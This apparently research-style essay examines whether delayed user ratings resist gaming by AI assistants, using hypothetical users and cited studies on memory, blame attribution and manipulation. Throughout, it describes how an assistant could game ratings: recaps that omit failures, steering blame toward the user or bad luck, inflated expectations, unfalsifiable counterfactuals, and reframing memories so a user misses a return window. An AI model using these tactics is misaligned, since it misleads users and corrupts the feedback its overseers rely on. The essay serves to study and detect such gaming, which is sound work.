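Some philosophers argue that a tool people rely on closely enough can become part of their remembering. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, applies this idea to a man who relies on a chatbot to remind him of his favourite places in New York. If the chatbot adds a museum that doesn't exist, Osler argues, the error distorts the man's own process of remembering. She also discusses automatic photo montages of family Christmases, which may leave out pictures of arguments and so suggest that the family always got on well. Even if the philosophical claim is wrong, the more Omar relies on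 the assistant to know what happened, the less likely he is to search his own memory for something it left out.

*Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) describes something similar among bereaved people, based on interviews with 26 people in China who used chatbots that imitate someone who has died. One woman said that talking to the chatbot had strengthened her memories of her grandmother. Another said that she would gradually forget her father's stubborn and stern side, because she did not want him to become like that. The users had chosen much of the information the chatbots were given, and grief can make people idealise the dead without any technology. The study did not test their memories or include a comparison group, so it can't show how much the chatbots contributed.

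### Checking for omissions

A fact-checker would approve Omar's recap because all six of its statements are true. Checking stored memories for accuracy can also miss what was left out. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had told ChatGPT. This suggests that most entries are faithful to the conversations, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT also stored users' complaints.

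To check whether a recap is complete, the company needs a record of events from a source other than the agent, such as the laptop's battery log. It also needs to know which of those events the agent was told about. If the agent was never told about the dead batteries, it did not hide them, though its recap can still mislead Omar.

The company must then decide what counts as a fair selection. If a summary picked six of Omar's nine occasions at random, the chance of leaving out all three failures would be 1 in 84. Such an omission looks suspicious, but there may be a good reason for it, such as Omar having asked for a list of finished jobs. Over thousands of recaps, the company could compare how often the agent mentions known successes and known failures. If the agent includes 80% of the successes and 30% of the failures, the company should find out why.

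An agent could pass such a count by mentioning every failure briefly and vaguely after several paragraphs of good news. A better check would measure the impression the recap gives. The company could show the recap to one group of people and the full list of events to another, then ask both groups to rate how well the month had gone. If the recap group consistently gave higher ratings, the recap would be misleading even though every statement in it was true.

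## Who gets the credit or blame for an outcome?

A delayed rating is partly a judgment about causes. Ruth can remember all six dead batteries and still not know what score to enter, because to rate how helpful the assistant was, she has to decide how much of her month was due to the assistant. It recommended the laptop, but she set the screen brightness herself, and she may have been unlucky with the battery.

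Suppose she starts from a neutral score of 3 and would take off two points if she blamed the assistant entirely for the batteries. Her score then depends on how she explains them:

| Ruth's explanation | Share of the blame she gives the assistant | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant promised a full day without checking | 90% | 1.2 |
| She kept the screen at full brightness | 30% | 2.4 |
| She happened to get a faulty battery | 10% | 2.8 |

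The laptop fails on the same six days in each row. Credit works the same way as blame. Suppose the good screen would add two points to her rating if she gave the assistant all the credit for it, and the battery would subtract two if she gave it all the blame. If she gives it half of each, the two cancel and she enters 3. If the assistant persuades her to give it 80% of the credit and only 20% of the blame, she enters 3 + 1.6 − 0.4 = 4.2, even though her experience that month and her memory of it are the same.

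### Credit for oneself, blame for others

People tend to attribute good events to themselves and bad events to other causes, a pattern called the *self-serving bias*. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) combined 266 studies of this bias and describe people as giving more "internal, stable, and global" explanations for good events, meaning causes that lie in themselves, last, and affect much of their lives. Coalson's honours thesis reports their average effect as 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

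If uncorrected, this bias would lower the assistant's rating. Ruth might give it 20% of the credit for the screen and 80% of the blame for the battery, and enter 1.8. If an even split were correct, an agent that persuaded her of this would raise her rating to 3.0 and make it more accurate. An agent that kept persuading her until she entered 4.2 would be gaming the rating.

Self-serving bias may be weaker when people share a task. In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Self-Serving Attribution Biases*, Allen, Robson and colleagues (2019) found that athletes in organised sport claimed more personal responsibility for their team's successes than for its failures. However, the effect size was only 0.28, based on four studies, and the review found some publication bias. A user and an assistant may be more like a team than like one person taking an exam, though nobody knows how far the comparison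 holds.

The self-serving bias also affects which excuses are likely to work. Ruth has more reason to resist the idea that she used the laptop badly than the idea that the battery came from a bad batch, which clears both her and the assistant.

### Sharing blame with a machine

Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame the AI or the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that made a harmful mistake with bank loans. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. In one study, people who imagined being the human on the team rated their own responsibility at 55.6 out of 100 when their partner was an AI and 45.3 when it was another person. People who judged somebody else in that position rated that person's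 responsibility at 64.1 with an AI partner and 55.1 with a human one.

Participants held a human more responsible when that person's partner was an AI, even when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to people seeing an AI as less free to choose its actions, and present the effect as strong enough to counteract the self-serving bias. But the bias remained in their data, since participants judged themselves eight to ten points more leniently than others with either partner. The researchers did not preregister the studies.

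Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that blame depends on who made the decision. In their story, a user told an AI to make money, and it did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants gave the AI a blame score of 73.7 out of 100 and the user 49.7. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI scored 47.4 and the user 86.7. This story spelled out what each party did, while the loan story left it open, which may explain much of the difference between their results. When people can't tell who caused a failure, they may assume the human was in charge.

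An assistant could exploit this by presenting its advice as the user's own instruction. For example, it could tell Ruth, "You asked for something light, and this was the lightest in your budget." Users may also be ready to believe that they asked badly. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who watched an AI misbehave also faulted the person talking to it, and the more experienced users often blamed poor prompting. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) connects such findings to the "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for how the nearest human operator can end up with too much of the responsibility.

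All these participants were judging stories or other people's conversations, many about crime or discrimination. None had lived with a disappointing purchase or rated an adviser. People's ratings also may not directly reflect whom they blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* describes an earlier study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Ruth might likewise blame herself and still feel the company owes her something.

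### Good advice with bad luck

Even if Ruth correctly traces her trouble to the recommendation, it may have been sensible and still turned out badly. People tend to rate such decisions lower because of the result, which psychologists call *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor performed a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. When the researchers asked eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias anyway.

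In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated this experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.10 standard deviations, larger than in the original. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, it was still 0.64.

Judging advice by its outcome is reasonable when the user has little else to go on. Suppose half of all assistants are careful and recommend a bad laptop 10% of the time, while the other half are careless and do so 40% of the time. After one bad laptop, the chance that Ruth's assistant is careless rises from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. But if she already knew that it had read the independent tests and had warned her of a 10% risk, she would learn nothing more about its care from the failure. Baron and Hershey make the same distinction, and they gave their participants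 everything the doctor knew so that the outcome could not serve as a clue.

Outcome bias makes delayed ratings unfair and noisy even when no agent is gaming them. Suppose one assistant's advice works out for 80% of users and another's for 70%, and that users give 5 after a success and 2 after a failure. If each assistant has one user, the worse assistant gets the higher score 14% of the time, and they tie 62% of the time. The long-run averages, 4.4 and 4.1, reflect the difference in quality, but the company needs about 150 ratings of each assistant before the gap is twice its standard error.

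Collecting more ratings does not remove every distortion. Suppose a $40 warranty saves 5% of buyers a $1,200 repair. It is worth $60 on average, so recommending it leaves buyers $20 better off. But 95% of them never use it, and if they see it as wasted money, each might give 3 instead of 4. The other 5% might give 5 instead of 1, the highest rating they can give. The average rating then falls by 0.75, so training would discourage good advice.

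### Whose idea was it?

To assign credit and blame, Ruth also has to remember who contributed what. This depends on source memory, the memory of where an idea, fact or decision came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested source memory in 184 participants. They produced 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence about each. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each one they remembered working on, they said where the idea and the wording had come from.

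| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. Accuracy fell most when people had mixed their own work with the chatbot's. In the first row, the odds of being right about the idea are 92.4 to 7.6, or about 12 to 1. Compared with the first row, the odds are 95% lower in the second (about 0.6 to 1) and 86% lower in the third.

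Participants claimed more than six in ten of the chatbot's ideas as their own if they had written the sentence (second row). They credited the chatbot with more than a third of their own ideas if it had written the sentence (third row). In both cases, they mistook the writer of the sentence for the source of the idea. They saw the sentence again but not the idea, so some may have inferred the idea's source from the wording.

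A further model, which separated memory from guessing, estimated that participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When they guessed, they tended to credit themselves for ideas and the chatbot for sentences. They also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. When they had developed a chatbot's idea themselves, they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong about its source.

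If the assistant suggested a light laptop and Ruth then read reviews and made her own case for it, she might later remember the whole plan as hers. She would then neither credit the assistant for the screen nor blame it for the battery. If she had the idea and the assistant wrote it up as a neat comparison, she might remember the idea as the assistant's. An agent could therefore gain credit just by polishing the wording of users' own ideas. However, the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues did not involve advice or purchases, and its participants could not look up their old conversations, as Ruth probably could.

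A user who remembers who did what may still be wrong about which step caused the outcome. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval strategy game with one AI adviser for defence and another for attack. The score depended mainly on when players sent out their defenders. After a bad result, many left their defence unchanged in the next game and delayed their attacks. The researchers interpret this as blaming the wrong decision, although players may simply have been more cautious after a loss. Ruth's month included a recommendation and two sessions about settings, and she might blame the latest session for a problem that began with the purchase.

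Parakh and Feigh also describe earlier work in which people tended to share responsibility with an AI for good outcomes but to blame either the AI or the human alone for bad ones. If users respond this way to the results of an AI's advice, a small, well-timed nudge could shift nearly all the blame from one to the other.

### Apologies and excuses

After a failure, an assistant can sometimes win more approval by accepting the blame than by passing it on. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which robots preserved trust better by accepting responsibility, for instance by citing a fault in an internal module, than by shifting blame. Another study it describes found that human-like agents restored trust better by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents did so better by blaming their surroundings. A conversational assistant may seem more human-like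 than machine-like, in which case training on ratings might teach it to apologise.

In a preregistered experiment, 162 people chose between pairs of apologies from a chatbot that had made a mistake. They generally preferred an apology that explained the error to a bare "I'm sorry" or an expression of sympathy. But they preferred sympathy when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked solving problems, and they had no clear preference when it had invented a reference.

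An explanation can both apologize for a mistake and excuse it. In the careers case, the chatbot apologized by explaining that its assumption was biased and came from stereotypes in its training data. Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apology people liked, and every conversation ended with the chatbot correcting its mistake. But Ruth's assistant cannot restore the six afternoons she lost, and the experiment did not test whether an apology would change how much a user like her blamed the assistant a month later.

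### The laptop Ruth never bought

An agent trained on delayed ratings has several ways to influence how users share out credit and blame:

| What the assistant tells Ruth | What it changes | What she could check |
|---|---|---|
| "The screen I picked out for you is doing well." | Credit for a success | Their first conversation |
| "The battery would last if you lowered the brightness." | Blame, towards her own use | Whether lowering it helps |
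| "This model had a bad batch of batteries." | Blame, towards circumstances | Reports from the maker and other owners |
| "The cheaper laptop would have broken by now." | The standard of comparison | Almost nothing about her own case |

The last message changes what she compares her month with, but not her memory or her explanation of the batteries. In the earlier example, her month was worth +10 and the cheaper laptop would have given her +20. If she believes the cheaper one would have broken and left her at −15, the advice seems to have left her 25 points better off instead of 10 points worse off.

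Baron and Hershey found some evidence that such comparisons affect judgments. In one experiment, 40 people rated decisions about gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his choice 9.3 on average if he learned that the gamble would have paid out, and 15.1 if he learned that it would have paid nothing. He received $200 either way, and participants knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the gamble. Across all the gambles, the result of the option not taken moved ratings by about 5 points, roughly half as much as the result of the option taken. The researchers presented these results as facts, so the experiment does not show how much weight Ruth would give to an assistant's unsupported claim.

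She would find such a claim hard to refute, because she never owned the cheaper laptop. A colleague's may be working perfectly, but the assistant can answer that hers would have been knocked around more on trains. Product tests can show how often that laptop fails, which makes the claim more or less likely but doesn't settle what would have happened to hers. If the assistant says only that the cheaper laptop *might* have broken, the claim is true, because any laptop might break.

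A company can check these claims in bulk more easily than Ruth can check one. If the agent tells 1,000 buyers that the rejected model would have broken within a month, but it broke that soon for only 3% of similar buyers who chose it, about 970 of the claims are false. The check fails if the agent mentions only true comparisons that favour its advice. For example, it could tell Ruth when the cheaper laptop gets a bad review but not when that laptop's price drops.

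### Choosing which cause to mention

Many explanations that raise a rating are correct. If Ruth's battery died because she kept the screen at full brightness, the assistant should tell her so she can prevent it from happening again. Her rating may rise because she blames the assistant less, and it may also become more accurate.

Credit and blame are hard to assign because most failures have more than one cause. Lawyers call something a "but-for" cause if the harm would not have happened without it, and Carro and Lagnado call the problem of picking among such causes *cause selection*. Perhaps Ruth's battery would have lasted if her screen had been dimmer, if the train had had a socket, or if the assistant had recommended the other laptop. All three statements can be true. Ruth had told the assistant that the battery must last a working day, but if it mentioned only the first two causes, she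 would think she had caused the problem.

As with selective recaps, the company can look for a pattern across many users. Suppose engineers examine 100 battery complaints and find that a different recommendation would have prevented 60 of them and a different setting would have prevented 50, with some complaints in both groups. If the agent mentions the setting in 45 of its replies and its own recommendation in 5, it is selecting causes in its own favour, even if all 50 statements are correct. The company should also compare successes, because an agent that credits its recommendation for good results and blames the user's settings for bad ones is applying two standards, regardless of which causes are real.

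## Are delayed ratings harder to game than immediate ones?

An agent can raise an immediate rating by inflating what the user expects, and it can raise a delayed rating by changing what the user remembers. Delayed ratings are harder to game when the agent can change the user's expectations more than the user's memories. That is probably true of advice about a laptop battery, but it is much less clear for advice about a marriage.

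### Adding expectation to the model

The formula used so far, rating = 1 + 3b + m, covers the benefit b and the shift in recollection m. It needs another term, h, for the points that an inflated expectation adds. On the evening Ruth buys her laptop, she has no outcome to recollect, so m is 0:

immediate rating = 1 + 3b + h

By the thirtieth day, the outcome may have corrected her expectation. If k is the share of h that remains,

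delayed rating = 1 + 3b + m + kh

Gaming adds h to the immediate rating and m + kh to the delayed one. The delayed rating is therefore harder to game when

m < (1 − k)h

Suppose an assistant can add 1 point to a rating by inflating the user's expectations and, if the rating is delayed, another 0.4 by shaping what the user remembers. The share of the first effect that remains after the user sees the outcome is k. If k is 0, waiting cuts the gain from gaming from 1 point to 0.4. If k is 0.5, the gain is 0.9, so waiting barely helps. If k is 1, the gain is 1.4, so waiting makes gaming more rewarding. A disappointed user might rate the assistant lower than if it had promised less, which would make k negative.

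The formula makes immediate ratings look better than they are, because it assumes that an honestly advised user would foresee the benefit exactly. On the first evening, Ruth can't really tell which of two honest recommendations would serve her better. An agent that improved its advice might therefore get little reward for it until the outcome appeared.

The shopping study by Liang and colleagues gives a rough idea of h. Ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by about a point once buyers knew the outcome, although disappointment may explain some of the fall.

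Nobody has measured m in the same way. In the colonoscopy trial by Redelmeier and colleagues, a gentler ending lowered remembered discomfort by half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, equivalent to 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If that is typical, an agent would need a technique about five times as strong to make the delayed rating as easy to game as the immediate one. But the doctors used one fixed technique, whereas an agent in training could try thousands of messages and combine the ones that worked.

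### What the outcome adds

Waiting helps mainly because the outcome gives the user evidence that the agent doesn't control. Suppose the assistant's assurance leaves Ruth 90% sure that she has a good battery, which would fail on 5% of days, and not a bad one, which would fail on 30%. She then sees six failures in twenty days. A bad battery makes this result more likely by a factor of

(0.30/0.05)⁶ × (0.70/0.95)¹⁴ ≈ 650

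Her odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a good battery become 9 to 650, so she is now about 1% sure that it is good. If a bolder assurance had made her 99% sure at the start, she would still end up only about 13% sure.

Weaker evidence corrects an inflated expectation much less. If Ruth had asked about changing careers, a mixed first month might be only twice as likely after bad advice as after good advice. Her confidence in the advice would then fall only from 90% to 82%, so most of the inflation would remain.

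Delayed ratings also give users time to learn from other people and sources that a claim was false. In the BITE study, a colleague's reply exposed an assistant's mistake about a workplace policy. If Ruth has a 20% chance each week of hearing or reading something that exposes a false claim, she has a 59% chance of finding out within four weeks. Few users would find out between the end of a conversation and an immediate rating.

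A shift in recollection may also fade before the user gives a rating, though there is little evidence that it does. If a cheerful recap initially adds 0.4 points and its effect halves every week, it adds only 0.05 points after three weeks. But psychologists know little about how long retrieval-induced forgetting lasts, and people who had talked to the GPT-4 chatbot in the robbery experiment accepted as many false details after a week as on the first day.

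### What a longer wait gives the agent

The outcome affects the rating only through what the user remembers. If Ruth recalls four of her six failures and counts the other days as good, the same calculation makes her 48% sure that the battery is good. If she recalls only two, she is 98% sure, which is more than before she used the laptop.

An agent that sends a user a recap every week doesn't need any single recap to have a lasting effect. Sharma and colleagues suggest training assistants on users' long-term outcomes, and separately suggest that assistants could check in with users occasionally, as people do in relationships. Either might help users, but if a company measured long-term outcomes by asking users about them, the check-ins would give the assistant chances to influence their answers beforehand.

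Users may also forget what the assistant promised. On the first evening, Ruth knows that it assured her the battery would last a full working day. A month later, she may remember only that it recommended a light laptop with a good screen, and the six times the battery died seem less serious without the promise. Forgetting the promise would reduce the disappointment that could otherwise lead her to rate the assistant lower for exaggerating.

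Delayed ratings also miss more users who leave. Sharma and colleagues note that someone who regrets acting on an assistant's guidance may not come back to say so. An immediate rating would miss the regret too, but it would include that person.

Gaming is also harder to detect when ratings come a month later. An auditor can check an immediate rating by reading one conversation, which contains most of what the assistant did to earn it. For a delayed rating, the auditor needs every conversation that preceded it and some knowledge of the outcome, and each message may look harmless by itself. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, writes that its current safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Developers would also discover problems later. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within three days, but a fault that showed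 up only in thirty-day ratings could affect users for a month before anyone noticed.

Even a delay of a few minutes can create new biases. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, describes models that predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up. Users typically clicked at the end of a conversation, when people and chatbots exchange thanks and good wishes, and the researchers found that this encouraged flattery. When the chatbot asked a clarifying question, users tended to rate the concrete answer that followed rather than the question. The models therefore favoured long answers over questions, even though a question may have made the later answer useful.

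The models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the quality of the last response. After these findings and a failed experiment, the team used the predictions as extra scores for ranking candidate responses rather than training on them directly. Identifying which message led to a thumbs-up is probably even harder across a month of conversations than within one.

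### Approval before and after users acted

Sharma and colleagues provide the best field evidence, because some of the Claude users in their data had acted on the assistant's output before rating it. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", those that could lead a user to a false belief, a value judgment that was not really the user's own, or an action at odds with the user's values. For example, the assistant might confirm that a neighbour was spying on the user, declare a partner "toxic", or write a breakup message for the user to send word for word.

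They called the disempowerment "actualized" when the conversation contained signs that it had happened. For example, a user might say that they sent the message and wish they had trusted their own intuition.

To compare ratings, the researchers used 563,612 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these, 79.8% had a thumbs-up.

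| What the classifiers found in the conversation | Approval compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Potential for a false belief, an inauthentic value judgment or a misaligned action | Higher for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had adopted a value judgment at odds with their own | Much lower |

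This fits the formula fairly well. When someone sends a message and gets an angry reply or none, little of the inflated expectation survives. Someone who adopts a conspiracy theory may never meet evidence they accept, so k stays close to 1. Some of the users with false beliefs had lost money or damaged their relationships after acting on those beliefs, and most still expressed belief instead of regret. A bad outcome apparently doesn't correct a rating if the user doesn't connect it with the advice.

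However, the contrast is partly built into the definitions. The classifiers often detected a misaligned action by the user's regret, and people who have just written that they regret following the assistant will tend to give it a thumbs-down. The classifiers detected false beliefs by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which already express approval. Users who acted on bad advice and felt fine about it would be hard to detect this way.

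The result for value judgments needs particular caution. Sharma and colleagues report low approval for the rated conversations that had actualized value judgment distortion, but they found no such conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million from one week in December 2025.

That doesn't fully resolve the problem, because the researchers found no positive examples of value judgment distortion to test their classifier on while developing it on rated conversations. The classifier must have flagged some conversations later, since there is an approval rate for them, but nobody had shown that it could identify this distortion correctly. The low approval might come from unhappy users whose conversations the classifier had mislabeled. The result for actions is somewhat firmer, because the researchers had at least a handful of examples to check.

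Timing may explain part of the higher approval for conversations with disempowerment potential. Both these conversations and thumbs-up ratings became more common over the period, but the researchers compared approval with a single average for the whole period. From June to October 2025, about 83% of ratings were positive. If all the conversations with disempowerment potential had taken place in those months, their approval would have been about three points above the overall average even if users liked them no more than other conversations. Regretted actions also became more common over time, so the trend cannot explain the low approval after them.

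Actualized cases were rare in the December sample. The classifiers found signs of misaligned action in 0.018% of conversations (about 270) and of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% (about 720). Adopted false beliefs were more common in the rated data, reaching about 1% of conversations in August 2025, but people who give feedback may differ from other users. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow someone who sent a message and complained about it in a new chat days later.

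Most importantly, these are only correlations, and nobody asked the same user both before and after they acted. They don't show that delayed ratings would have worked better as a training signal, or what would have happened if Anthropic had trained Claude to raise those ratings.

Higher approval from users does not automatically teach an assistant to seek that approval. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, on 360 invented conversations designed to invite disempowering replies. They sampled 32 responses to each conversation from Claude and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more responses did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. Combining user ratings with other signals may therefore weaken the incentive to game both immediate and delayed ratings, though the other signals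 in this test did not eliminate disempowering replies.

### Which outcomes make waiting worthwhile?

How much a delay helps depends on what the user can see by the time of the rating. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that an inflated expectation would add 1 point to an immediate rating in every row:

| Kind of outcome | Example | Expectation that survives (kh) | Shift in recollection (m) | Gain from gaming a delayed rating |
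|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly visible and measurable | Whether a battery lasts a working day | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ambiguous | Whether a career change was wise | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Never observed | What a former partner privately thinks | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

When an outcome is visible and measurable, delayed ratings should remain harder to game than immediate ones unless the delay causes serious problems. Ruth knows what she asked for and whether she got it. Users can likewise check whether a booking exists or a program runs.

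Immediate and delayed ratings come out nearly even in the ambiguous row, and a slightly smaller m would favour waiting. Assistants already seem more inclined to please users on some ambiguous subjects. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance from Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships. Immediate ratings are therefore a poor safeguard for relationship advice, but delayed ratings may be no better, because a relationship gives the agent plenty of mixed evidence to reinterpret later.

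Delaying a rating removes almost none of the inflated expectation when the user never observes the outcome, which is common. Among the Claude conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, the most frequent subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. If the assistant assures a user that a former partner still loves them, a month of silence may not prove it wrong, particularly if the assistant offers an explanation for the silence.

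A company could collect both ratings and train on the lower one. Under the formula, gaming would add only the smaller of h and m + kh, so the combined score would never be easier to game than either rating alone. In the table, the gain would be 0.2 for the battery and 1 for the other two examples. But good advice can be unwelcome at first. If Omar rated an honest warning 2 out of 5 today and 4 next month, the company would train on the 2, as if the warning were bad advice.

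*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes another way to combine earlier and later signals. It describes work by Han and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to predict users' positive reactions. This improved results in live use but also created pressure towards reward hacking. The newer method predicts several user behaviours over different periods. If a response scores well only because it encourages one suspicious behaviour, developers can identify that behaviour and count it against the response. The method still depends on some of these behaviours reflecting whether the user benefited, which is hard to ensure when nobody observes the outcome.

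Delayed ratings work better for purchases, bookings, repairs and similar tasks, where the user can check the result against a clear requirement, especially if the agent has little contact with the user before the rating. For advice about careers, relationships or long-term health, they work better only if the company can keep the agent's influence on what the user remembers smaller than the exaggeration that seeing the outcome corrects. If the user will never learn how the advice turned out, a delayed rating is no harder to game than an immediate one, and the company will probably get fewer responses.

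## When does reframing the past help users, and when does it manipulate them?

Therapists, teachers and friends often change how people see the past. A teacher may persuade a student that a failed exam taught her how to study, and a friend may help someone see a divorce as the end of a bad marriage rather than a personal failure. Few people would call this manipulation, and a rule that stopped an assistant from influencing how users see their past would forbid a good deal of help. But an agent trained on delayed ratings could learn to offer the same comfort because it raises the score.

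### Finding something good in a bad memory

Psychologists call changing how one feels about a situation by interpreting it differently *cognitive reappraisal*. In *Finding positive meaning in memories of negative events adaptively updates memory* (2021), Speer, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 102 people to write about 12 bad memories each. One group then wrote about something positive in each memory, such as a lesson they had learned. The other groups wrote about negative or neutral aspects, or did an unrelated task. When everyone recalled the same memories a week later, the positive group's feelings about them had improved more than any other group's, by 0.64 to 0.81 standard deviations.

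In a second experiment, with 91 people, writing about the good side of memories had an advantage of about half a standard deviation over simply recalling them, both after a week and after two months. The content of the memories had changed too. About a tenth of what the positive group recalled came from what they had written about the good side. They recalled about as many details as the comparison group, but a smaller share came from their first account (67% compared with 80% after a week).

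An assistant could easily copy this procedure by asking Ruth about a bad afternoon and then asking what she gained from it. But the participants found the positive meaning themselves, and nobody in the experiment was trying to earn a good rating from them. An assistant might suggest a meaning to Ruth, and might choose whichever one earned the best ratings.

The techniques that help people feel better may also make their memories less accurate. The review *Controlling unwanted memories* describes an experiment in which people learned a set of 20 objects and, two days later, a second set. If researchers reminded them of the first set before they learned the second, they later recalled some objects from the second set as part of the first. MIT Media Lab researchers found that AI-edited pictures can also distort people's memories, and they suggest that such pictures could be used to reframe memories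 in therapy.

The evidence that reappraisal programmes improve mental health is weaker than the evidence that reappraisal changes feelings. *Cognitive reappraisal in mHealth interventions to foster mental health in adults* combined 30 randomized trials of programmes delivered on phones and similar devices, with 3,904 participants. The average benefit was 0.34 standard deviations. The programmes helped with anxiety and depressive symptoms, but there was no evidence that they improved well-being or reduced general distress. Most programmes also taught other skills, and most trials had a high risk of bias.

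### When feeling better gets in the way

Whether reappraisal helps seems to depend on how much control people have over their situation. *Psychological Resilience*, a review of how people regulate their feelings in adversity, describes several studies that link reappraisal to greater resilience when people have little control. When people have more control, the studies find no such link or even a negative one. A likely reason is that bad feelings motivate people to act, so someone who feels better about a fixable problem may leave it alone. The review cites recent studies in which reappraisal appeared to discourage political action during an election and health precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

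Suppose the shop accepts returns for 35 days. If the assistant helps Ruth feel better about her laptop on day 28, she may keep a machine that she could have exchanged for a better one. On day 40 the same words would do her much less harm, because she can no longer return it. A company that judged the message by its wording alone would miss this difference.

### One recap, three accounts of manipulation

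On day 28, the assistant writes to Ruth: "Your battery ran out on six afternoons this month. That pushed you to do your hardest translating in the mornings, and you met every deadline." All of this is true, and unlike Omar's recap it mentions the failures. Nobody at the company wrote the message. Ruth doesn't know that training made such messages common because they raised ratings.

Manipulation usually means influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but philosophers have no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

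*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. The paper discusses graphic warnings on cigarette packets, whose influence isn't hidden in this sense because smokers can easily guess why the warnings are there. But if smokers learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings so that people would drink instead, they would rightly feel manipulated. Ruth probably assumes that the recap is there to help her. If it is there because it raises ratings, its purpose is hidden in much the same way, even though every word is true.

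Robert Noggle's 1996 account focuses instead on what the influence does to a person's beliefs, desires and emotions. Each has an ideal. For example, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. Manipulating someone means trying to move them away from these ideals. If Ruth can no longer return the laptop, mild satisfaction with her productive mornings may suit her situation. But if she still has a week to return it, the recap draws her attention away from what matters for that choice.

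Two examples in *Online Manipulation* show how these accounts can disagree. In the first, you ought not to drink, but your friends openly parade fine martinis in front of you. Noggle's account would count this as manipulation because they have made you want something you have reason to avoid. Susser and colleagues disagree, because you can see what your friends are doing and decide for yourself. In the second, other friends secretly plan to stop you drinking by posting articles about alcohol and weight gain where you will see them. You make a better decision as a result, but Susser and colleagues say your friends have manipulated you.

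Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, offer four concepts for judging AI systems instead of a single definition:

- *Incentive* has much the same sense as before. The recap raises ratings, so the incentive is there.
- A system has *intent* if its behaviour looks like the result of reasoning or planning towards some objective. One sign would be that the assistant changed its recaps whenever they stopped working.
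- *Covertness* is how unaware the user is of the way the system is trying to change them. Ruth knows the assistant wrote to her, but not how training selected the message.
- One way to define *harm* is that the person would have been better off without the action. If the recap stops Ruth from returning the laptop, it probably harms her.

The table applies all three approaches to variations on the recap. It leaves out intent, which depends on how the system works, not on the return date.

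| Version of the recap | Hidden influence | Noggle's account | Carroll and colleagues' concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too late to return, purpose hidden | Manipulative | Probably not manipulative | Incentive and covertness, little harm |
| Still time to return, purpose hidden | Manipulative | Manipulative | Incentive, covertness and probable harm |
| Still time to return, purpose disclosed | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Incentive and probable harm, little covertness |

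The accounts conflict on the first and last rows. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, and that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded. On that view, the last recap would be persuasion if it were honestly labeled and Ruth accepted it, although it could still make her miss out on a better laptop.

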